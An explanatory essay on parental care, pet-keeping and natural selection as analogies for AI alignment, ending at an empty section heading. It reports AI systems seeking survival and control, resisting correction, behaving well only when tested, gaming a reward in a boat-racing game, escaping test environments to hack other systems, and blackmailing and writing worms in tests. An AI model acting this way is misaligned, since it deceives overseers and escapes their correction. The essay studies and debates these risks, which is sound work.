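# Parents, pets and natural selection as analogies for AI alignment

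## What the comparisons are and the terms they need

Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems behave as people intend, use three analogies for the systems they build: parents looking after babies who cannot say what is wrong, people and domestic animals looking after each other, and natural selection, which has left many creatures with appetites that once helped their ancestors reproduce. They draw very different conclusions. Some take parental love as evidence that a stronger mind can reliably serve a weaker one. Others take the human taste for junk food as evidence that a mind trained for one thing can end up wanting another.

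The crying baby is the simplest case. A cry gives a parent less information about its cause than most people suppose. For *Infant cries convey both stable and dynamic information about age and identity*, Lockhart-Bouron, Anikin and colleagues (2023) recorded 24 babies at home between the ages of 15 days and three and a half months. They cut the recordings into 39,201 single cries and sorted these by cause into hunger, discomfort and isolation. Adults listened to one baby's cries until they were familiar with them, then tried to name the cause of new cries from the same baby. Guessing would be right 33.3% of the time. In one experiment 146 listeners were right 34.8% of the time, and in another 102 listeners were right 35.4% of the time, even though they learned the correct answer after every practice cry. Parents did no better than people without children. These listeners heard only short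 cries, whereas a parent at home also knows when the baby last ate. Pain cries are probably an exception, but the recordings held too few to check. The researchers conclude that a cry conveys who is crying and how distressed the baby is, but not why.

So the parent tries things (a feed, a clean nappy, being held) and stops when the crying stops. The parent here is the carer, the party that serves, and the baby is the dependant, the party whose welfare is at stake. The end of the crying is a proxy, a measurable cue that usually, but not always, goes with the thing that matters. A dummy will quieten a hungry baby for a while without feeding it. Lockhart-Bouron and colleagues had to rely on the same proxy because the babies couldn't say why they were crying. They labelled each cry by the action that ended it, and this label matched the parents' own guess in 75% of cases. A proxy can also be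 an inner drive, such as the discomfort that a parent feels at the sound and wants to end.

Ancestors who answered their children's cries presumably left more surviving children than those who did not, and biologists use this to explain why the drive to respond to cries exists. A target is an outcome, such as surviving children, that people take a selecting or training process to favour.

Alignment can then mean either the degree to which one agent's actions serve the aims or welfare of another agent, or the degree to which they serve the target of the process that shaped the first agent. A couple who adopt an unrelated child and raise it well are closely aligned with the child but appear poorly aligned with the target of natural selection.

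The AI literature uses the word even more loosely. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that it has many definitions, not all of them compatible, and that a common one covers an AI's goals and values as well as its behaviour. Scientists cannot yet tell what coherent goals or values today's systems have, if any, so in practice most research settles for making AI behave as intended. Researchers still have to choose what "intended" covers. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) lists five things that a system might follow, taken from the philosopher Iason Gabriel: instructions, intentions, preferences, interests and values. A baby gives no instructions and has no considered values, so its parent has to go by its interests and whatever preferences it shows. On the plainest view that *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical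 Priorities* (2026) describes, a system is aligned when it reliably carries out the tasks its users give it, a standard nobody would use to judge a parent.

### Three comparisons that people mix

One comparison puts the AI in the role of the carer. Its best-known advocate is Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks. According to Fortune (2025), he says that a baby and its mother are the only known case in which the less intelligent party controls the cleverer one. He hopes for AI systems that have something like a maternal instinct and, in most cases, would not want to lose it.

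People who talk about "raising" an AI put it in the child's place instead. The developer is the parent, and the worry is that the AI may not keep the values it was taught, just as children brought up in a faith sometimes leave it. Selective breeding, in which people choose which animals reproduce, is a similar comparison because the breeder, like the developer, shapes something for a purpose. The breeder may want a calm dog, and the developer a helpful chatbot.

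The remaining comparison treats the AI as an evolved species and natural selection as its trainer. The target is inclusive fitness, roughly the reproductive success of an organism and its relatives. Nate Soares, who co-wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Eliezer Yudkowsky, gave a standard example on the podcast Clearer Thinking. Enjoying sweet and fatty food led ancestral humans to eat healthily, but it stopped doing so after people invented fast food. The general claim, as Robin Hanson paraphrases it in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (2025), is that even if you know selection or training produced a mind, you know little about what it will want outside the conditions that produced it.

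| Comparison | In the developer's place | In the AI's place | In the beneficiary's place |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI as carer | Natural selection, which gave parents their drives | The parent | The baby |
| AI as child or bred animal | The parent or the breeder | The child or the animal | For a child, mostly the child itself; for a bred animal, mostly the breeder or owner |
| AI as evolved species | Natural selection | The species, usually humans | Nobody; there is only a target, inclusive fitness |

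The roles in these analogies only partly match those in AI development. Good parents raise a child largely for the child's own sake, while developers train an AI largely for the sake of other people, so in that respect a sheepdog is a closer match than a daughter. When the AI is compared to an evolved species, no one fills the role of beneficiary, because natural selection has no wishes. A person can therefore be misaligned with natural selection's target without letting anyone down.

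A lot of confusion arises because the same person can illustrate opposite lessons. A mother who loves her baby and uses contraception to avoid having another succeeds at serving her baby but may well fail at serving inclusive fitness. Someone who says evolution solved alignment and someone who says it failed can therefore both be describing her correctly.

### Natural selection, inclusive fitness and Hamilton's rule

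Natural selection occurs when individuals differ, offspring inherit some of the differences, and some of the inherited variants lead to more offspring than others. Those variants become more common over the generations. A trait that helps others but puts its bearer at a disadvantage therefore seems like it should disappear. For example, a vervet monkey that calls out when it sees a predator draws attention to itself, while a silent neighbour hears the warning without taking that risk. Biologists call such behaviour altruistic because it lowers the helper's expected number of offspring and raises another's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biological Altruism* explains that the term doesn't imply any intention to help.

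The biologist W. D. Hamilton gave the standard answer. Hamilton (1964), in *The Genetical Evolution of Social Behaviour. I*, started from the fact that relatives tend to carry copies of the same genes. If a gene makes its bearer help a relative, the relative may carry the gene too, and then the help produces further copies of it. Let $c$ be the cost to the helper and $b$ the benefit to the recipient, both in expected offspring. Let $r$ be their relatedness: the probability that, at a given place in the genome, the two share a gene because both inherited it from the same ancestor. (This is not overall DNA similarity, which is high between any two members of a species.) The gene loses $c$ through the helper and gains, on average, $r \times b$ through the recipient. It spreads when

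$$rb > c.$$

In Hamilton's rule, relatedness is one half between parent and child and between full siblings, one quarter between half-siblings, and one eighth between first cousins.

Suppose a bird gives up raising one chick of its own to help its full sister, so that $c = 1$ and $r = 1/2$. If the help lets the sister raise three extra chicks, then $rb = 1.5$, which is more than 1, and a gene for helping spreads. If she raises only one extra chick, $rb = 0.5$ and the gene declines. For the gene to spread, the help has to bring more than two extra chicks for a full sister, more than four for a half-sister and more than eight for a cousin. Hamilton wrote that in his model world nobody would die for any single person, but everybody would die to save more than two brothers.

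When such help has a net benefit, it raises the helper's inclusive fitness. An organism's inclusive fitness is its effect on its own reproduction plus its effects on its relatives' reproduction, each weighted by relatedness. Hamilton described it as personal fitness after removing the effects of neighbours' help or harm and adding the organism's effects on those neighbours, multiplied by $r$. Suppose a bird raises two chicks, one of which survives only because a neighbour helped to feed it, and also enables its full sister to raise two more. Its inclusive fitness is $(2 - 1) + \tfrac{1}{2} \times 2 = 2$. Rubin, in *Inclusive Fitness and Kin Selection* (2024), describes this as counting the offspring that an organism causes rather than the offspring that it has. She also warns that biologists still argue over the exact definition. It is also disputed whether selection maximises inclusive fitness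 outside models like Hamilton's.

The most important point for the AI comparisons is that an animal can satisfy Hamilton's rule without recognising its kin or calculating how closely they are related, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out. It can help whoever is close by, because relatives tend to live near each other. Many birds care for whatever young they find in their nest, which are usually their own. Cuckoos exploit this by laying in other birds' nests. In the terms used for the crying baby, the foster parent is a carer, "a chick in my nest" is the proxy, and the cuckoo chick matches the proxy but not the target. The foster parent still gives the chick excellent care, so it is aligned with its dependant but not with the target.

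Hamilton saw nothing special in the bond between parent and offspring apart from its closeness and "a certain fundamental asymmetry". Their relatedness is one half rather than one, which leaves room for conflict between them.

### How training works, and why new conditions are the worry

A modern AI model is a neural network, which is a web of simple units joined by connections. Each connection has a strength, called its weight. Nobody writes the weights by hand. As the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the process, developers first show the model billions or trillions of examples, and whenever the model makes a mistake, an algorithm adjusts the weights to improve its performance. The usual method is gradient descent. For every weight, the algorithm works out how the measured error would change if that weight rose slightly, and then moves the weight a small step in the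 direction that reduces the error:

$$w_{\text{new}} = w_{\text{old}} - \eta \, \frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

Here $L$ is the error, the fraction is its slope with respect to the weight $w$, and $\eta$ (eta) is the step size. For example, a weight of 0.50 with a slope of 2 and a step size of 0.01 becomes 0.48. The algorithm updates all the weights at once and repeats this a very large number of times.

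After this first stage, developers usually add reinforcement learning, which uses a reward signal. A reward signal is a score, or in an animal a brain response, that strengthens the behaviour that came before it. For a chatbot, the score may reflect which answers people preferred, or whether mathematics or code passed a check. The algorithm then adjusts the weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely. The score is a proxy, as the end of the crying was, because an answer that a person likes is usually helpful but need not be.

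Even a model with a perfect score could behave badly in new conditions, because developers can measure its behaviour only in the conditions they set up. Generalisation is how behaviour learned in one set of conditions carries over to others, and the training data often do not determine it. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) gives the example of an AI that learns to judge whether computer code is correct from a human engineer's labels, which are always right. The AI might learn to predict whether the code is correct, or it might learn to predict what the engineer would say. Both policies get full marks in training, but they give different answers on code that the engineer would misjudge. Researchers use the term goal misgeneralisation when a system stays capable in new conditions but pursues a goal other than the one its developers trained it on.

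Researchers have deliberately produced this failure in small systems. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) describes a simulated mouse in a maze that earns reward for reaching cheese. Agents from every training method reliably collected the cheese when it was in the corner, but some failed when it was elsewhere. The researchers then scored the same agents on reaching the corner, which no agent had ever been rewarded for, and those that did poorly on cheese tended to do well on corners. They could still find their way around the maze, but they went to the wrong place. Performance on the changed mazes depended on the training method and the mix of mazes in training, so the failure was not inevitable. The experiment shows that the failure can happen in a toy setting, but it is weak evidence of how often it happens in a large language model.

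### Where the positions part

People who agree on every definition above still disagree about what the natural cases imply for AI, and much of that disagreement is about biology. The warning from human evolution depends on selection having had a target and on humans having drifted away from it. If selection maximises nothing in particular, it had no target. If people today still serve their reproductive success fairly well, the drift is too small to support the warning. The hopeful reading of parental care is weaker the more parents respond to cues that a cuckoo could imitate rather than to their child's actual welfare.

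The other disputes concern the machines. Gradient descent adjusts the inside of a network directly, while a breeder can only choose which animals mate and a parent has to rely mostly on talk and example. How much we can learn from any natural case depends on which of these processes AI training most resembles, and that may differ between stages of training. *The Selfish Machine* discusses the related point that natural selection is ruthlessly competitive, so any mind it produced, even an alien one, might plausibly share human vices such as selfishness and a hunger for power. Optimists about AI reply that the comparison fails here because people, rather than natural selection, build AI systems.

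The comparison also depends on the carer. A parent who cannot tell from a cry whether a baby is hungry or lonely can try one thing and then another. It is unclear how far a machine could do the same for adults, whose wants cannot be judged by whether they are crying. It is also unclear why the machine would keep caring for them. A baby's only hold over its mother comes from her own drives and the people around her. Hinton's proposal requires such drives to last in a system that is far more capable than the people it looks after and may not need them for anything.

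## The case for parental care as a model for AI

Geoffrey Hinton and the psychologist Alison Gopnik both hope that care can work where control fails, but they assign the role of parent differently. Hinton wants AI to be the parent and humanity the baby. For Gopnik, the parents are the people who build AI, and she asks what they could learn from how people raise children who will one day make up their own minds.

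### The AI as parent

Hinton set out his proposal in August 2025 at Ai4, an industry conference in Las Vegas, and was still arguing for it in October 2026 at Starmus, a science festival in Tenerife. His argument, taken from across his talks and interviews, has five steps.

1. Any AI system that acts in the world and is smart enough will soon adopt two subgoals, staying alive and getting more control, as Hinton said in the talk that Rogelberg (2025) covered in *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models*. Presumably this is because both help with almost any other goal. A system that someone has switched off cannot finish its task.
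2. Keeping such a system submissive will fail once it is much smarter than people, because it will find ways around their restrictions. Hinton said it could control them as easily as an adult can bribe a three-year-old with candy, according to zhangxinyue (2025), in *'Godfather of AI' Warns Superintelligence May Wipe Out Humanity Without "Maternal Instincts"*.
3. A mother is far more capable than her baby, yet its cry gets her out of bed. Hinton's explanation, as reported by Zhao (2025), in *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover*, is that she cannot tolerate the crying, that hormones reward her for nurturing the baby, and that she genuinely cares.
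4. A system with this kind of care would keep it, even if it could rewrite its own code. ABC Color reports how he put this at Starmus: a mother may long to sleep when her child cries, but she would not want to lose her instincts, because she knows that the baby would suffer.
5. Some AI mothers will go wrong anyway, and only other AI mothers will be strong enough to restrain them.

An AI that really cared about people would have reason not to rewrite its code to remove that care, because it would judge the change by its current goals and count the loss as a harm to people. But the same reasoning protects any goal, good or bad. A system that mainly wanted people to praise it would also keep that goal and resist anyone who tried to correct it. Developers would therefore have to get the care right before the system could resist them. The reasoning also covers only deliberate removal, and care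 might weaken without any decision, as when exhausted parents lose patience.

If Hinton is right that smart agents seek survival and control, a caring AI would still seek both, for the sake of those who depend on it. A mother likewise needs to stay alive to look after her baby, and she controls nearly everything in its life.

In August 2025 Hinton said that he did not know how to build such an AI technically, Entrepreneur reports. Four months later he told Zhao that he had held the view for only a few months, and at a Toronto conference in 2026 he called it "the best I can do here, so far", according to BetaKit. He spoke again in August 2026, a month after the AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had escaped test environments and hacked into other systems. Egan (2026), in *Godfather of AI*, quotes him as saying that people "have to figure out how" to make AIs care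 more about us than about themselves, and might manage it "because we're still in control". At Starmus he asked whether there was still time. *AI Godfather Geoffrey Hinton Warns Humanity Is 'Toast'* (IBTimes UK, 2026) notes that researchers have no reliable method for making a superintelligent system put human safety first.

Hinton therefore claims only that people may survive living alongside a machine if somebody can build lasting care into it. Checking that the care is real would be another problem. In the same Starmus talk, he said that an AI that can tell when people are testing it may behave well only for the test. He called this the Volkswagen effect, after the carmaker that cheated on its emissions tests.

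Some people who find the parental model promising argue that developers need to make a machine care about people if it is to serve them, but do not need a complete list of human values first. A father, for example, may have no idea what his young sons will want from life. He cannot be aligned with goals they have not yet formed, but he wants them to be well and to find their own way, and he will give up a lot for that.

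The argument shows that caring for someone is different from knowing their goals, but the father still knows a great deal about his sons' welfare. He was once a child himself, and he knows without research that they need food, sleep and company. A machine without that background would need some other way to work out what helps. Developers also can't learn from his example how to make a machine care. If they reward a system for acting as though it cares, it may come to care or may only learn to act that way, and the two could look the same until the rewards stop.

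### Does a baby control its mother?

A lawyer who takes instructions from a client with no legal training looks like a counterexample to Hinton's claim that only a baby controls someone more intelligent, but the client has money and courts to fall back on. A baby has nothing of the kind, so Hinton's "only" is roughly right if we leave out cases where someone else enforces the arrangement. (A cat that gets its owner up at six to feed it is another candidate.)

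The word "control" is harder to defend. In AI safety, it usually includes the power to stop a system or change its course when it would otherwise continue. A baby can wake its mother, but she decides what to do next. A cry conveys distress much better than its cause, so it works more like an alarm than an instruction. The mother can also override the baby's protests, as when she straps it into a car seat or takes it to be vaccinated while it screams, and if she misjudges what it needs, it can only keep crying.

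A baby has a lot of influence over its mother but little control. Hinton's wording at Starmus was closer to this, when he said that a baby's cry can determine what its mother does because her instinct pushes her to attend to it. The baby did not give her that instinct. Hinton could fairly reply that the proposal only needs babies to get looked after, which most of them do, but this gives up the reassuring idea that the baby controls its mother. People who handed control to an AI mother would be relying on its care, and if the developers had got that slightly wrong, nobody could correct it.

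### Whether the instinct exists, and whether people would stay babies

Harrison Dupré, in *The “Godfather of AI” Has a Bizarre Plan to Save Humanity*, objects that Hinton wants to copy a maternal instinct that may not exist. Pregnancy and parenthood do change the brain, she writes, but many women feel no immediate bond with their baby, and researchers keep finding that mothers often learn the bond over time. She quotes the journalist Chelsea Conaboy, who argues that the idea that women alone have a biological selflessness that switches on instantly is fairly modern, and that men built it up over decades.

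This counts against the phrase "maternal instinct" more than against the proposal. Hinton's argument only requires that some carers reliably look after weak dependants. They need not be women, and the feeling need not arrive when the child is born. If people learn to bond by looking after a child, that may even be good news for AI developers, who can train their systems but can't rely on hormones.

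It does make social surroundings matter more, though. Hinton said that social pressure, as well as biology, pushes mothers to care for their children. A mother who neglects her baby may have to answer to relatives, doctors and eventually a court. A superintelligent carer would answer only to other AI carers, and that would help only if they cared about people themselves. Some human parents neglect or abuse their children despite the pressure. A country with millions of families can find new homes for some of those children, but if a handful of AI systems looked after everybody, one that neglected or abused people could cause a catastrophe.

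Other critics dislike the role Hinton gives people. zhangxinyue reports that Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist known for her work on machine vision, called it "the wrong way to frame it" at the same 2025 conference. She wants AI that preserves human dignity and agency. Emmett Shear, who runs the alignment company Softmax, suggested a cooperative partnership between people and machines. Harrison Dupré doubts that dominating AI and becoming its helpless babies are the only options.

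Hinton accepts some of this. He told Zhao that the leaders of technology companies would probably resist the idea because they assume that humans must always stay in charge. One of his slides in Toronto described AI mothers who want people to be happy and "to realize their full but rather limited potential". A defender could add that good mothers bring up children to leave home, but children leave home because they catch up with their parents, and people would not catch up with a superintelligence. For people, growing up would have to mean something else, perhaps continuing to make their own decisions even where the AI would make better ones.

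Li's objection concerns the kind of life people should want, and it doesn't refute Hinton's prediction about submission. If much smarter systems do escape human control, people's dignity will depend on what those systems are disposed to allow. The stronger partner in Shear's partnership would also need a reason to stay.

### What good care would add to present methods

Brian Christian approaches the same problem from the engineering side. His *Computational Frameworks for Human Care* (2025) traces how each new training method has changed the relationship between people and machines, and he thinks the changes lead towards care.

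In basic reinforcement learning, a person writes the scoring rule by hand, which Christian compares to a superior setting incentives for a subordinate. This goes wrong when the rule has a loophole. In 2016 Dario Amodei, then a researcher at OpenAI, rewarded an AI for points in a boat-racing game, expecting it to race well, but it learned to circle a harbour endlessly, collecting bonus items. Parents make the same mistake. The economist Joshua Gans paid his daughter a dollar each time she helped her little brother use the toilet, then found she was force-feeding him water. But Gans was caring for his daughter, and the dollar was a short-term tactic within a relationship that had other aims. In reinforcement learning, the score is the only aim, and the person who hopes to benefit has to design it.

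In inverse reinforcement learning, which researchers introduced around the turn of the millennium, a machine watches what a person does, infers what goal would explain it and adopts that goal as its own. A team at Stanford used this method to teach a radio-controlled helicopter to do stunts that human pilots had demonstrated. Christian sees the relationship as more like that of a teacher and an apprentice. Children do something similar at 18 months, when they will open a door for an adult whose hands are full. Taking on another person's goals is a large part of care. But the person has to be able to demonstrate the goal, however imperfectly, which is difficult for a small child or a frail old man. A machine that adopts whatever goal it sees would also adopt harmful ones, so it would help a compulsive gambler to gamble.

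In 2017, researchers at DeepMind and OpenAI removed the need for a demonstration. They wanted a simulated robot to do a backflip, which nobody could easily score with a formula or perform by joystick. The system showed a person two clips of its movements at a time and asked which was closer to a backflip. After a few hundred choices, made over about an hour, the robot could do one. Developers then applied the method to language by paying workers to compare pairs of answers, which led to ChatGPT. Christian describes the result as the response a focus group would most approve of. Other people's preferences now count as well as the user's, which is partly why a chatbot will refuse to help someone build a bomb.

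Parents constantly refuse their children things, but Christian does not think these methods settle when a machine should refuse. He suggests several reasons a parent might. The parent may have preferences of their own, such as not wanting the child to be electrocuted. They may act for the adult the child will become, or put the child's higher goals ahead of a passing one. Or they may do what is good for the child, whatever the child wants. These reasons can conflict, and the data to decide between them are often missing. Netflix, for example, has plenty of data on what people click and how long they watch, but it is much less clear whether a late-night binge did them any good.

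He also thinks that true care has to help people look after each other and, where possible, stop needing care. He makes an exception for hospice patients, though he wants something of the same spirit in their care. As a warning, he cites E. M. Forster's 1909 story "The Machine Stops", in which a machine feeds, houses and medically treats everyone until they cannot live without it. Hinton's AI mother would have to avoid creating that dependence, and human approval is a poor guide to whether it does, because people tend to approve of help at the moment they get it.

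In Forster's story, people gradually lose the knowledge needed to run their own civilisation as machines take over more of the work, a danger the computer scientist Stuart Russell calls "human enfeeblement". *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI* (Rousse, 2026) argues that people could also lose the ability to care about things. Rousse divides this ability into four skills that need practice: noticing that something matters, putting it into words, committing to it without guarantees, and working on it with others by making requests and promises. For example, someone who is vaguely unhappy at work may find out why by struggling to write a complaint. If an AI drafts the complaint straight away, they skip that struggle and may not find out. Rousse wants designers to go "from catering to caring", and would judge a system partly by whether it supports or replaces this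 kind of effort.

Rousse offers no measurements, so this is a prediction about how AI will affect people. It is plausible for people who hand over everything, but someone who hands over only the complaint may spend the time saved on something they care about more.

### The AI as child

Rousse reads Christian as describing two relationships: people now train AI somewhat as parents raise a child, and AI may later look after people, once it is more capable than they are. Gopnik is mainly concerned with the first.

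Gopnik argues in *A Very Human Answer to One of AI's Deepest Dilemmas* that humans have always had an alignment problem, because they have always had to produce intelligent, independent beings who share their values but can also change or reject them. She doubts that a machine could simply learn our goals and pursue them, because we often don't know our own goals and they conflict, as when someone wants to write but keeps scrolling. She also thinks that real intelligence includes setting new goals when the world changes. Each generation grows up in slightly different conditions from the last, so children who copied their parents exactly would be badly prepared. Good carers pass on what they know and value, and give children a protected place to experiment with it.

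Alignment here means something looser than obedience. A daughter who leaves her parents' religion may still have been brought up well. Gopnik says the values this process produces have by and large served the whole human community, "at least, so far".

Gopnik also distinguishes care from contract. Most theories of morality and economics explain cooperation as a trade in which each side gives up something for something better, as when a tenant pays rent and the landlord mends the roof. A helpless infant can't offer its father such a trade. He extends his own interests to include the infant's, so the baby's wellbeing becomes one of the things he wants. If advanced AI systems stop needing anything from people, people will have nothing to trade and a contract will protect them poorly, but care might still protect them. Gopnik instead applies the idea to how people should treat AIs. If truly autonomous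 AIs ever appear, she writes, people will have to care for them and help them form their own goals. Her model is Ted Chiang's novella *The Lifecycle of Software Objects*, whose characters raise intelligent AIs and have to work out when to dictate and when to let go.

Gopnik's evidence comes from human children, who are born with human needs and feelings. The same upbringing might produce something different in a machine. She also tolerates children rejecting their parents' values, but one teenager who rejects them all usually does limited damage, whereas an AI might do much more. Rousse points out that caring is morally neutral, since members of a drug cartel care about their operation too. An AI brought up to have concerns of its own could acquire bad ones.

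The idea of raising AI dates back to at least 1950, when Alan Turing wrote about "child machines", although he had in mind educating them by reward and punishment. *Theories of Parenting and Their Application to Artificial Intelligence* (Croeser and Eckersley, 2019) asks developers to expect AI to turn out different from them, as children do from their parents, and to think harder about how much control they should have. It also warns that data gathered from an unjust world will teach AI that world's injustices. Hinton does not usually cast AI as the child, but he has since made a similar point. El HuffPost's *El Nobel que dejó Google avisa* reports him asking whether you would give your child the diaries of serial killers to read.

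Croeser and Eckersley noticed that the comparison fails in one respect. A child who learns a lesson is still the same child afterwards, but developers who retrain a neural network may wipe out what it had learned before. What looks like one long upbringing could therefore be a series of replacements.

The most detailed recent proposal is by Mossakowski and Grass (2026), in *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem*. Much of the alignment literature recommends tighter control as systems approach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches nearly all human experts across a wide range of intellectual work. Mossakowski and Grass recommend loosening control instead. In what they call autonomy-supporting parenting, developers begin with strong guidance and gradually hand over decisions, starting in limited areas, while maintaining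 the relationship through dialogue and negotiation. The aim is for the AI to hold its values as its own. Developers would consider the AI's preferences when designing its rewards, negotiate its guiding principles with it, and discuss updates with it instead of simply announcing a shutdown, as they would now.

They argue that control has to succeed forever, because a single failure could be catastrophic. With gradual parenting, early failures come while the system is weak and people can still recover. They admit that giving up control carries considerable risks, but they think an AGI under permanent control would very probably rebel. Researchers could test their prediction that AI raised this way would be more stable, cheat and deceive less, and make better decisions in situations its training did not cover.

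So far they have one case, a system called Cade that runs on Anthropic's Claude model. Cade emailed them after they had posted an early version of their paper. At first a human operator approved everything Cade did in the outside world. Over about three months, Cade and the operator negotiated more freedom for it, including writing its own emails. Cade also keeps a log of "folds", occasions when its trained compliance overrode its stated positions. Of seven logged incidents, it failed to notice six as they happened and held its position in the other.

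Mossakowski and Grass call this an initial proof of concept, and it shows that someone can loosen control of a system in stages. It provides very little evidence about whether the result is safe, because the account comes from Cade and its operator, there was no comparison system, and it is unclear how far Cade can develop values of its own. The log is also an odd measure of progress. It records how well Cade sticks to its own positions against its training, so a developer who thought the training was right would count the one success as a failure.

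### When the child outgrows the parent early

A human child usually takes about eighteen years to grow up, and for most of that time its parents are stronger and know more. Its judgement has time to develop before it can do much harm. An AI system may become able to do serious harm before it develops good judgement. The systems that broke out of their test environments in 2026 were already skilled enough to hack other organisations, while Hinton, Gopnik and their critics were still debating how anyone might teach a machine to care.

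Mossakowski and Grass would make each new freedom depend on demonstrated cooperation. This works as long as the parent can judge whether the cooperation is genuine. But they cite experiments in which models recognised that they were being tested and behaved strategically, an example of Hinton's Volkswagen effect. Similarly, a teenager who has learned what his parents want to hear can earn a later curfew without becoming more trustworthy. His parents can take the later curfew back if he abuses it, but developers could withdraw a freedom only from a system they could still restrain.

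Mossakowski and Grass accept that parenting will end, and that nobody can be sure the grown-up AGI's values will be compatible with ours. Once parenting is over, they rely mostly on cooperation between equals. They hope that people will stay interesting to AGI through creativity, emotion and the ability to surprise it, and that the two sides can agree on a lasting peace. But this is a contract in Gopnik's sense, and it depends on people having something to offer that AGI cannot easily produce for itself. If people have nothing like that to offer, they will need the AGI to care about them anyway, as the mother does in Hinton's analogy, and they will need to have taught it to care while they were still its parents.

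## The case that human evolution warns against trusting training

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares do not think anyone yet knows how to teach a machine to care about people. Training strengthens good behaviour, but a system can behave well for many different reasons. They illustrate this with human evolution in "You Don't Get What You Train For", a chapter of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* explains that the chapter responds to the natural assumption that developers who keep selecting for friendly responses will end up with a friendly AI.

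Set out as premises, the argument runs like this:

1. Natural selection favoured one outcome, reproductive success. (Biology.)
2. It produced minds that want other things, such as sweet food, sex, friendship and the wellbeing of their children. (Biology.)
3. When those minds gained new options, such as contraception, what they wanted and what selection had favoured came apart. (Biology, with some history.)
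4. AI training also selects on outcomes. It adjusts a network until the behaviour comes out right, whatever inner drives produce that behaviour. (Machines.)
5. So a model trained towards a target may come to want something else, and the difference may not show until the model has options that it lacked in training. (Machines.)

Even if everything here about people is true, the conclusion about AI may not follow, because gradient descent may differ from natural selection in ways that matter. Yudkowsky and Soares also have a separate argument about machines, so their conclusion could still hold if some of the biology is wrong.

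### Carrying out adaptations

The idea that selection gave people wants other than reproduction is older than the AI debate. An adaptation is a feature of body or mind that spread because it helped ancestors to reproduce. Tooby and Cosmides argue in *The Past Explains the Present* (1990), a founding work of evolutionary psychology, that adaptations cause an animal's behaviour and that past conditions alone explain why it has those adaptations. If the behaviour still helps the animal to reproduce, it does so because the present happens to resemble the past in the relevant ways.

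People who make this case argue that the opposite view confuses natural selection with the pursuit of a goal. Natural selection keeps whatever reproduces, which looks a little like pursuing a goal. Some parts of the mind really do pursue goals, such as staying warm or protecting an infant. People who confuse the two conclude that evolution's "goal" must be the animal's goal too.

A woman who salts her eggs is carrying out an adaptation, not computing her fitness. If she were a fitness maximiser, we could ask how the salt will help her or her relatives have more children. Evolutionary psychologists would instead ask what makes salt taste good to her, and how that preference once suited the body's need for salt and the chances of finding it.

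A chess computer also just carries out instructions, but we can say it is trying to win because it scores each position by how good it is for winning. People aren't trying to reproduce in the same sense, because nothing in a person's head scores breakfast by its effect on their descendants. Biologists often model animals as if they maximised fitness, and Tooby and Cosmides accept this as a useful fiction, provided nobody takes it literally.

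In *Thou Art Godshatter*, Yudkowsky asks why selection didn't make fitness the only human motive. He imagines an Evolution Fairy designing women who would look after their grandchildren, then kill themselves once they were too ill to be worth feeding, which is an obvious improvement by the fairy's standard. But a brain can pursue only what it can represent, and nobody had the concept of natural selection until less than two centuries ago. Motives like hunger and affection worked without anyone having to understand why.

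### What new options do to old wants

A taste for sweetness led people to energy as long as sweet foods contained it. Sucralose, a sweetener with almost no calories, provides the taste without the energy. Robin Hanson's paraphrase of the argument in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* lists sucralose, ice cream and contraception as things that would have been very hard to predict from what selection favoured.

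Yudkowsky's example is an alien who studies human evolution and predicts that people will want to eat bear fat with honey and salt flakes, but they chose ice cream instead. The alien correctly predicted the fat and sugar and missed only the specific food. If developers could predict an AI's wants that well, they would know a good deal about it, though perhaps not enough to trust it with everything. Sucralose supports Yudkowsky's argument better, because it satisfies the desire for sweetness without supplying the energy that made the desire useful.

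He also thinks the break can come late. In "AGI Ruin", his 2022 list of reasons to expect disaster from AI, he says that humans were still in line with reproductive fitness when they took up farming, some 40,000 years into a 50,000-year rise, and broke with it later, in a burst of technology too fast for selection to respond to. Anyone watching before then would have seen a very long record of good behaviour. *Evolution suggests robust rather than fragile generalization of alignment properties*, which quotes the passage, disputes this history. But if Yudkowsky is right, years of good behaviour from an AI would be little evidence of what it would do with much greater powers.

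### The step from people to machines

The separate argument about machines appears in the book's online supplement, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares work. MIRI's *Why would an AI steer toward anything other than what it was…* describes a hypothetical AI trained to paint a barn red. The AI might have come to like moving its arm in smooth, regular patterns, getting approving looks, or seeing bright colours. Most likely it would have a jumble of such preferences. Any of them would get the barn painted, so the training cannot select between them. A much more capable AI that liked bright colours might go on to paint other things besides the barn.

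This reasoning doesn't depend on biology, and it also applies to the AI that learns to predict an engineer's labels instead of whether the code is correct. Human evolution adds an example, though only one, of generally intelligent minds in which the gap between what they want and what evolution selected for had large effects.

MIRI's *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species* calls both natural selection and gradient descent optimisers that blindly adjust inner parameters until the outward behaviour is right. It says an important difference is that gradient descent can pass far more information into the system it shapes, so a network can learn many more patterns from training than selection can encode in a genome. That might let developers specify what they want in much more detail, but it might equally let a network learn to imitate friendliness in detail without being friendly,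 much as a sober person can predict what a drunk person will say. Critics think the processes differ more than this, and *selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* compares gradient descent to a breeder instead of natural selection.

Today's AI systems are helpful most of the time, which looks like evidence against the argument. MIRI's *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?* replies that an AI that deeply wants to help and an AI with odd drives that usually lead it to help would both behave well in ordinary use, so we have to look at unusual cases to tell them apart. MIRI's examples include Claude Opus 4, a 2025 Anthropic model that resorted to blackmail and wrote worms (malicious programs that copy themselves) in tests. These incidents are good evidence that the model's helpfulness had limits its developers had not intended, but much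 weaker evidence about what it wanted, or whether it had stable wants at all.

### A modest claim and a stronger one

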